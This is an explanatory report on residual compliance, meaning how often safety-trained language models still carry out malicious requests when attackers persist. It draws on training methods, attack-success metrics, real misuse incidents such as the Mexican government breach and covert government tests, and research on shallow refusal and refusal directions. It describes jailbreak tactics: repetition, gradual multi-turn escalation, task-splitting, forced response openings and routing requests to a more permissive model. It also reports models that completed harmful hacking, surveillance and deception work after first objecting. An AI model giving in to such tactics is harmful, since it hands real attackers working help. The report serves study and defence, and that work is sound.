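# Residual compliance of safety-trained AI systems under sustained adversarial attack

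## What do refusal and residual compliance mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that build these models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), use safety training to teach them to decline harmful requests, such as writing malware or planning an attack, and to answer harmless ones. A refusal is a response that declines the whole request and supplies none of the harmful content. Safety training usually makes models refuse harmful requests. Residual compliance refers to the malicious requests that a safety-trained system still carries out, usually measured as a share of all the malicious requests it received. It matters most when an attacker keeps trying, as in a breach of Mexican government agencies in which an AI model first objected to the attacker's requests and later carried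 them out.

"Residual compliance" is a label of convenience. Most researchers describe the same thing from the attacker's side, as attack success. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, uses the term "residual jailbreak surface". A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it has learned to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, uses "unsafe-response rate", which covers ordinary harmful requests as well as disguised ones. These terms overlap but are not equivalent, so a figure reported under one may not hold for another.

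### How a model learns to refuse

A model is first trained on a very large body of text. The resulting "base model" continues whatever text it receives and has no habit of refusing. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, outlines the steps that turn a base model into an assistant. Developers teach refusal during these steps.

Demonstrations come first. Trainers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and adjust the model until it tends to produce responses like those. Some of the prompts are harmful, and the response that goes with them is a refusal. It takes surprisingly few. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. (The other 5% or so is residual compliance in its plainest form, before anybody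 has mounted an attack.) What training minimises at this stage, averaged over all the examples, is

loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th fragment of the demonstrated response, and π is the probability that the model gives to that fragment after everything before it. Harm appears nowhere in the formula. A refusal is a piece of text that training has made likely after certain prompts, in the same way that it has made a recipe likely after a question about soup.

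Next, people or an AI evaluator rank several responses to the same prompt, sometimes against written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that set out how their models should behave, called a "constitution" for Claude and the "Model Spec" at OpenAI. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which response the evaluators would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a team that looks for harmful outputs and can then have the trainers update the reward models.

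How a developer combines these steps seems to affect the resulting model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three open models to refuse: plain demonstrations, demonstrations that include a chain of reasoning, and preference comparisons. The method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. They warn against treating any current method as a reliable defence where security is critical.

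### A tendency and not a rule

The model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text rather than running code that checks for malware and stops. Most products then choose among those fragments with some randomness, so the same request can be refused once and answered five minutes later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each, with the same wording and the default randomness of a common tool for running models. For half of the requests, a judge model classified at least one response as harmful compliance. It had classified none that way in the study's baseline run, which used the same unaltered requests. The researchers call this "probabilistic suppression". Llama 2 is old and the exact share depends a good deal on the judge, but newer models choose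 their words in the same way.

The figures for current systems are also rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. Across the systems in the MLCommons benchmark, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% were unsafe under attack.

A developer could increase refusals by training the model to decline anything that looks even slightly suspicious. But this would cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's request for help testing her own server. Developers therefore train models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that learns this distinction from examples will get some cases wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible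 for any model. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly says in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to malicious use.

### The layers around the model

Because models sometimes comply with requests they were trained to refuse, companies add other safeguards. OpenAI lists its layers as trained refusals, "system level safety classifiers", and offline detection and disruption. Anthropic takes a similar approach, which it calls defence in depth.

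A safeguard classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that checks the main model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a response. It can miss harmful content or flag harmless content. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request that narrowly evades them is still harmless. A blocked request can still get an answer. When a classifier blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, whose own training then determined the response. Instead of blocking a request that a classifier flags, Anthropic can also add instructions to the conversation that steer the model away from a harmful answer.

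Account monitoring works more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. If they find a serious violation, the company closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

Residual compliance primarily measures how often the model itself fails to refuse. When testers attack a finished product with its classifiers switched on, it measures how often the whole system fails. Suppose testers send 1,000 malicious requests to a model without classifiers, and it complies with 50. The model's residual compliance is 5%. If they send the same requests to the product and a classifier catches 45 of those 50 responses, the system's residual compliance is 0.5%. Banning the account the next morning doesn't change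 that figure, because the attacker already has five answers. A ban only prevents later attempts, which this kind of test doesn't count.

Anthropic's recent releases illustrate the gap between model and system. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A compliance rate for cyberattack requests on one of them would be a poor guide to the other. The *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states which configuration each test used. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, meaning one that takes actions on a computer, without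 the extra safeguards, including classifiers, that the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This result describes the model alone, and an attacker using the product would also have faced the classifiers.

Outside testers often cannot tell whether the model or something around it blocked a response. Franco sent requests to three Claude models through a commercial gateway and saw only the text that came back. Under one type of attack, Opus 4.8 returned a response to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. A missing response counts as resistance in either case.

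### From refusal to full compliance

Some responses are hard to classify as either refusals or answers. Suppose a bookshop's AI assistant has learned never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel, and a customer asks it who killed the count.

- **Full refusal.** The assistant declines to give away the ending and offers to talk about the author's other books.
- **Partial compliance.** It declines to give away the ending, then mentions that the killer was left-handed, which leaves two suspects. Or it puts up a spoiler warning and names the killer, but leaves out how and why.
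- **Full compliance.** It names the killer, the method and the motive.

Partial compliance means supplying some of the harmful help, with or without a warning or a stated refusal. A response's wording doesn't reliably show whether it helps. The remark about the left-handed killer came in a response that opened by declining, while an assistant may begin "Certainly, here is the solution" and then only summarise the first chapter. Franco notes that a single automated judge tends to count responses of the second kind as successes because they start out compliantly. Some responses neither refuse nor help. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues reviewed 50 responses from one model to requests that had been translated, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

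An answer can look like partial compliance when it only helps with the harmless part of a question. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes while leaving out detailed operational instructions. Such an answer is not partial compliance if the harmful substance really is missing, but it can take an expert to judge whether it is.

Some researchers put numbers on the scale. In StrongREJECT, a scoring method by Souly and colleagues that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues adapted, a judge first decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific it is (s) and how convincing (c), each from 1 to 5. The score is

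z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

and runs from 0 to 1. A response with s = 4 and c = 3 that is not a refusal scores 0.625. The study counted anything above 0.5 as a success, which turns the scale back into a yes or no. It also means that our bookshop assistant's left-handed hint would score zero if the judge took the opening words at face value and marked the response as a refusal.

### Counting successes

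Attack success rate is the usual measure of residual compliance, and the formula is short:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried × 100%

The success rate depends on whether "one attack" means one attempt or one request. Suppose a tester sends each of ten requests ten times, for 100 attempts. One request gets through six times, two others get through once each, and seven never do. By attempt, the rate is 8 out of 100, or 8%. By request, where a request counts as a success if any of its attempts worked, it is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If the eight successes had been spread across eight different requests, the rate by attempt would still be 8%, but the rate by request would be 80%.

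Nguyen, Menon and colleagues count successes by request, while Franco counts them by attempt. The choice can change the success rate considerably. Franco applied six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts, and a panel of judge models confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8. The success rate is 0.17% by attempt. If no request succeeded under more than one disguise, it is 1.0% by request.

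What counts as an "attempt" also varies. In a different attack in the same study, a second AI model tries many rewordings of a request and keeps the promising ones, and that whole search counts as one attempt. The rate by attempt for that attack is therefore close to a rate by request. Roughly, a rate by attempt measures how likely a single try is to succeed, while a rate by request measures how often a patient attacker eventually succeeds. Neither rate means much without the number of tries.

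### Three ways of persisting

A sustained attack is a series of attempts by one adversary to get harmful help, and it can take several shapes.

The simplest sustained attack is *repeating a request*, in the same words or in new ones, in a new conversation each time. The attacker hopes that randomness in the model's responses will eventually produce a compliant one, or that some phrasing will be one the training did not cover. The GAO describes automated attacks in which two or more AI systems refine the phrasing of a request, evaluate the results and repeat the process until an attempt succeeds.

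*Continuing a conversation* is different because everything the user and the model have written so far becomes part of the input for the next response. The GAO gives the example of an attacker who moves towards the harmful content in small steps, each of which looks benign. A test that sends only isolated requests does not cover this kind of attack, however many times it repeats them.

The attacker can also *return in new sessions*, perhaps days later, under another account, or with a different piece of the same task. Unless the product carries memory between conversations, the model starts with no record of what it refused before, and only the layers around it can connect the sessions. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account, because some misuse is only recognizable in aggregate. OpenAI has been extending its safeguards to cover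 context from several conversations. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra was trained so that its refusals can become more conservative for users whom the system has flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker with a flagged account may therefore face stricter refusals than a tester measured on an unflagged one.

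## What do records of real attacks and covert tests show?

Most figures on residual compliance come from tests that researchers designed. Real attackers sometimes leave records too, and investigators occasionally pose as customers to see what a product will give them. In many of these cases, the AI system refused at least once, and often more than once, but still gave the attacker substantial help.

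### The breach in Mexico

An attacker who began using Claude in December 2025 to break into the networks of Mexican government agencies left an unusually full record. The campaign lasted until mid-February 2026 and reached nine agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published a blog post about it on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. Claims Journal reports that Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to watch hackers online when they found publicly available material that included long conversations between the attacker and Claude.

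At first, Claude warned the attacker about malicious intent and objected that instructions to delete logs and command history were "red flags". The attacker then changed approach, and Claude went on to execute thousands of commands on government networks. An Anthropic representative said that the attacker had kept probing until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude occasionally refused demands even after the hacking was under way.

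According to Anthropic, the model refused some requests before the jailbreak, which didn't stop the attacker, and continued to refuse some afterward. This fits the view that refusal is a tendency that a jailbreak can weaken without eliminating, though the later refusals may also have occurred just because the attacker's demands became more blatant.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, an average of 32 prompts per session and nearly five commands per prompt. The attacker was using Claude as an agent through a tool called Claude Code, so a single prompt that Claude complied with could set off a series of actions. These figures don't give a compliance rate, which would require knowing how many of the 1,088 prompts were malicious and how many of those Claude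 refused.

According to Check Point Research, the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data harvested from the servers, then used its output to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Gambit told reporters that the attacker also turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, for instance to ask how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI, however, said that it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that violate its policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Both versions could be true if the models refused requests that looked like hacking but processed the stolen data because that looked like ordinary analysis. This is a guess that the public statements neither confirm nor rule out.

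Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. It said that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude and that a later model, Opus 4.6, has additional detectors for misuse.

The extent of the theft is disputed. Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, still classes the breach as harm that happened. But its explanation is labelled "AI generated" and relies on Gambit's report and expert analysis, so the entry adds little independent confirmation. Gambit also stood to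 gain from attention, since it released its research alongside news that it had raised $61 million.

The dispute doesn't much affect the study of refusals. Anthropic, which has its own records of the accounts, confirmed both the jailbreak and the continuing refusals. Both would still be true even if the attacker had taken much less data than Gambit believes.

In an earlier case of the same kind, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude into trying to break into 30 targets around the world, and a few attempts succeeded.

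### What Claude refused and what it did

Ten months later, Anthropic published a much longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from hacking and propaganda to weapons and biology. According to the company, the way of working it documented in November 2025 had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

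The attackers used models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (covertly harvesting a model's outputs to train another), none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic points out that these have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. That may well be part of the reason, but attackers also had fewer chances to misuse them, because Fable 5 came out in 2026, after the period under review had begun, and the general public cannot use Mythos.

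The hacking cases that open Anthropic's report mostly describe what the attackers achieved. One Russian espionage group, for example, had AI agents automatically rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic says little about whether Claude objected in these cases. Several later cases are more useful because they describe both refusals and completed work.

| Operation | What Claude or its safeguards refused | What Claude did |
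|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of spyware and phishing pages | Nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests | Helped write fake login pages, a program that records keystrokes, and tools for stealing mailboxes |
| Chinese security bodies monitoring dissidents | An attempt to produce a weekly report for suppressing unrest | After further prompting, wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target |
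| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda requests | Built many surveillance tools, including a browser extension that harvested people's identities |
| Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation, and fake personas on a large scale | Profiled vulnerable people, drafted recruitment messages and translated the replies |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Many requests, number not given | Worked on guidance software for rockets and missiles |
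| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Wrote propaganda scripts, and employment contracts that demanded political loyalty |
| Commercial election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | Several requests, including some after it had identified a dossier as political defamation | Helped build a voter-targeting system and a network of about a thousand fake accounts |

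Only the case of the Iranian spyware developer includes even a rough rate. If Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, its residual compliance on those was about 10%. But the developer also split projects into pieces that each looked like harmless web development, and Anthropic concedes that its safeguards performed less consistently against those. Much of the harmful software therefore seems to have come from requests that a test of openly malicious prompts would not include.

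Most of the other rows show a similar pattern. Claude tended to refuse requests that stated a harmful purpose and to complete the engineering or office work around them. For example, it refused to do explicit profiling for the Iranian surveillance units but built tools they could use to profile people themselves.

The refusals sometimes had an effect. In the Central African Republic, the operators gave up on naming people and attributed their claims to anonymous sources, which presumably protected someone from the security forces. The Yemeni engineers got their software, but they had to work around many blocked requests, and their one known test launch appears to have failed. Within hours, they were asking Claude why. With the Chinese security bodies, the refusal lasted only until the user prompted again.

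In other cases Claude seems to have refused little or nothing. A second Chinese security user ran surveillance work across many sessions without any intervention. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards, and had it remove a warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on phone numbers.

A company in China used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a small number of these samples, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but its reply stayed in character anyway. Recognising harm therefore does not guarantee that a model will refuse.

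One of the distillation cases is closer to an experiment. An AI developer that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning as training data sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. The vast majority failed, but the developer then reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign, so even a very low success rate was enough.

OpenAI has also published cases. In February 2026 it reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert influence operations. Here too, the openly hostile request came from someone who also asked for help with routine paperwork.

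### When the purpose is unclear

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to interpret. The people involved were working scientists, and the company says explicitly that it is not claiming they intended harm. It was worried because their research could serve either medicine or weapons and often had military or state connections, and because they hid their locations.

In two of the cases, Anthropic's safeguards worked as intended. In one, a classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. In the other, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of the weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, and Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical.

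Even a firm block had limited effect. The grant application had come through a platform that resold access to AI models, and its developer had set it up so that a competitor's model received the requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had presented it as a fix for over-refusal. What the platform's customers could get depended on the most permissive model available, and Claude's own refusal rate had become almost irrelevant to them.

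The remaining cases met little resistance. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The classifier let it through because the research was explicitly about weakening the virus. Two researchers who were designing or modifying toxins also worked largely without interruption. Anthropic says it intended this, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could have catastrophic effects, and these projects involved new compounds with possible medical uses.

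By the usual definition, this counts as residual compliance only if the requests were malicious, and nobody outside the laboratories can say whether they were. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably determine intent in such technical areas, and that developers should reserve the most advanced biological capabilities for users whose identity they have checked.

### Two covert tests

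Investigators who pose as customers at least know the intent behind their requests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes spring 2026 tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms in the United States. GAO's staff worked with experts to choose two scenarios, an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

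All four platforms produced information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack, and each took less than 12 hours. In every test, the prompts also triggered the platform's safeguards, such as refusals, removed content or a suspended account. GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO notes that none of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

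A commentary by Brinsa (2026), *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, adds that the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They got results only when they improvised in response to each system's answers. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result, but each one took under 12.

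The prepared prompts are perhaps the most instructive part. If GAO had used only those, it could have reported that all four platforms refused every prompt. All four failed after testers posing as amateurs kept trying for a few hours.

One company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or a malfunction.

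OpenAI objected to this picture of its product. In a letter to GAO, it said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policies. That is an excellent result for a model under attack. GAO looked at the outcome of the whole test and found a viable plan. The two findings are compatible, because a plan can be pieced together from many individually acceptable answers and a few unacceptable ones. But GAO's approach seems more useful for judging what a determined attacker can obtain.

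The tests have clear limits. Each platform was tested once, on one scenario, and GAO hasn't disclosed which result belongs to which company, so nobody can use the results to rank the products. Some steps in the plans were too dangerous or time-consuming to verify. All four companies have changed their products since the spring.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a broader test with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, CCDH researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and gave ten chatbots 18 scenarios in which the boys were planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user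 out of the attack.

International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that one platform also encouraged violence in seven test cases. In one of them, it told the user to "use a gun" against the head of a health insurance company. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said that a user could go from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes.

GAO's tests are a reason not to rely too heavily on a good result in this study. Claude performed best of the ten chatbots in late 2025. A few months later, GAO obtained a viable plan from Claude and three other platforms, all of which had refused at first. The versions and scenarios differed, so this doesn't prove that Claude got worse. The more likely explanation is that refusing a teenager most of the time is easier than holding out for hours against an adult determined to get past the refusals.

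### The attackers nobody recorded

None of these cases shows how often attacks on AI systems succeed. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Its report therefore leaves out people who asked Claude for malware and gave up after a refusal, as well as people who succeeded without being noticed.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of attackers who succeed, p the chance that a successful attack ends up in a published record, and q the chance that a failed one does. Then

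share of successes among recorded attacks = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

Public records of attacks can look almost the same even when the true success rates differ tenfold. Suppose that 1% of attackers succeed, and that 50% of successes and 0.5% of failures become public. About 50% of the recorded attacks will then be successes. Now suppose that 10% of attackers succeed but are better at hiding, so that only 5% of successes become public, while the rate for failures stays the same. About 53% of the recorded attacks will then be successes.

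We don't know p or q for any AI company. The Mexican case suggests that p depends heavily on luck, because the case became known through conversations that had ended up where strangers could read them. An attacker who handled files more carefully might have left nothing for Gambit to find.

A test that counts every attempt avoids this problem because it shows what share of attacks succeed, which no collection of incidents can do. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief 2026* (2026), for example, reports 420 multi-turn attacks, some on consumer chatbots and some on models reached through a developer interface. Of these, 145 (35%) ended with the system generating the harmful content in full. This figure combines results from systems that nearly always refuse and much weaker ones, and the attackers were auditors, who may be more or less skilled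 than real criminals.

The records occasionally show attackers giving up. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities to train its own model. Anthropic reports that the safeguards degraded these attempts until Zhipu abandoned them. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic could still see Zhipu's activity partly because Zhipu was still using a Claude model. If an attacker moves entirely to a rival's product, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether it has lost interest or is continuing elsewhere.

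## Why do safety-trained models still comply with some malicious requests?

Many of the attackers described above got help from models that had already refused them. Most published explanations attribute this to training, which teaches refusal unevenly. But even a perfectly trained model would carry out some malicious requests, because it can't always distinguish them from legitimate ones.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

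*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential early account, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

A single model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these objectives compete, and the model sometimes complies instead of refusing. Generalisation is also mismatched, because the original training text gives a model a vast range of abilities, while safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. The model may therefore be able to process a request in a form that it was never trained to refuse.

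The bookshop assistant that must not name the murderer has also learned to help students, so these two aims conflict when a student asks an essay question about the murderer's motives. And if it learned to refuse spoilers only from English examples, it may still give one when asked in Welsh.

The conflict is partly built into the formula that training maximises. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose methods GPT-4 inherited, it was roughly

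objective = reward − β × drift + γ × fit to ordinary text

Drift is how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β and γ are weights that the developer sets. Only the reward relates to safety, and the other two terms limit how much the model changes. Wei and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models would not remove this conflict.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons: a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and safety training may not cover every kind of input the model can understand. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models available, on 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests. With the requests unaltered, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. The researchers then built attacks around the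 two failures and compared some of them with near-identical controls. For example, GPT-4 complied with 25% of requests when extra instructions conflicted with refusing, and with none when those instructions were reversed. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got each model to comply.

Greater ability sometimes made models more likely to comply with malicious requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand requests written in a common text encoding, while GPT-4, a more capable model, understood them and complied with about a third.

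Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was only indirect, since they could not inspect the companies' models or training data. Their two categories are also very broad. A successful attack can usually be described afterward as a conflict of objectives or a gap in coverage, but developers cannot use either label to predict which requests will succeed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

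Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides more direct evidence from inside a model. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku began giving dangerous instructions after a word puzzle had concealed the topic. The model's internal activity already indicated that it should refuse, but features that promote grammar and consistency kept it going until the end of the sentence, and only then did it refuse. This is an example of competing objectives, but it covers one attack on one small model, and the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

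Developers can close particular gaps in coverage. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, although other attacks still succeeded on all 32 requests. By 2026, the fixed disguises in Franco's study almost never worked against Claude Opus 4.8. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but familiar disguises clearly work far less often than they did. Later sections discuss how far refusal extends to unfamiliar requests and attacks.

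The conflict between helpfulness and refusal is also less rigid than the 2023 account might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways to teach refusal, measuring both how often attacks worked and how often the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

| Safety training | Llama: successful attacks | Llama: harmless requests refused | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: harmless requests refused |
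|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Demonstrations | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference comparisons | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

In both models, training on preference comparisons led to more refusals of harmful requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones than training on plain demonstrations, though the training sets weren't identical, which may explain some of the difference. No method could do better on both counts if each extra refusal of a harmful request always brought a fixed number of refusals of harmless ones. Some residual compliance therefore comes from models being bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The two goals still conflict, though, and Gemma complied with more than a third of attacks when trained with the method that almost eliminated over-refusal.

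### The first words of a response

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few fragments, or tokens, of a response.

The safety-trained version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to a set of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%, which made it look almost as safe as the safety-trained version.

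The researchers then compared the two versions of the model at each position k in a harmful answer, using

D(k) = KL( π_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, the y's are the tokens of the answer so far, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. An extreme case makes the problem clear:

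P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

Safety training can stop a model from giving a harmful answer by changing only the first token of its response. If anything then changes that opening, including chance, the rest of the harmful answer can follow. This may partly explain why Llama 2 sometimes complied when researchers merely repeated a request. When the start of a harmful answer was already in place, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

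Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write demonstrations don't write responses that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it doesn't learn how to recover from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, added a mathematical explanation. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little left to correct in the later tokens. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its probabilities (which determines how much training can change them) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. At 99.5% certainty, the limit is a tenth of C. In the two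 Llama models they measured, however, the probabilities levelled off around 50%, where the limit equals C and rules out almost nothing. The argument is plausible but isn't a proof about real models, and the researchers describe their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a response can turn harmful after a long, proper refusal, so depth can't be the whole explanation. A safe model would also need to be able to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it begins.

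Training can make safety behavior less shallow, so that it extends beyond the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. When a response was started with ten harmful tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell from 51.5% to 2.9%. Against an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request, the rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, but describes a model that learns to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which extends the effects of safety training across the whole assessment.

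Stock refusal phrases also seem to encourage models to react to words like "blow up" instead of to what the user wants. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models either on standard refusals, which combine a stock phrase with reasons, or on the reasons alone. A model trained the standard way refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained without the stock phrases, Llama 3.1 answered 71% of one set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, up from 39%. Its compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

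Nearly all this evidence comes from small open models, but many newer systems write out their reasoning before they respond. Reasoning can help a model recognize a problem before it starts its answer, but it can also lead the model to justify complying. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, has separate categories for acknowledging that the model should refuse but deciding to comply anyway, reinterpreting the request as fictional or educational, and adding a warning and proceeding.

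### What happens inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat these as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one such direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction from the activations, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

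If this is right, refusal depends on something small and separable from a model's other abilities, which would help explain why refusal can fail while the model otherwise works normally.

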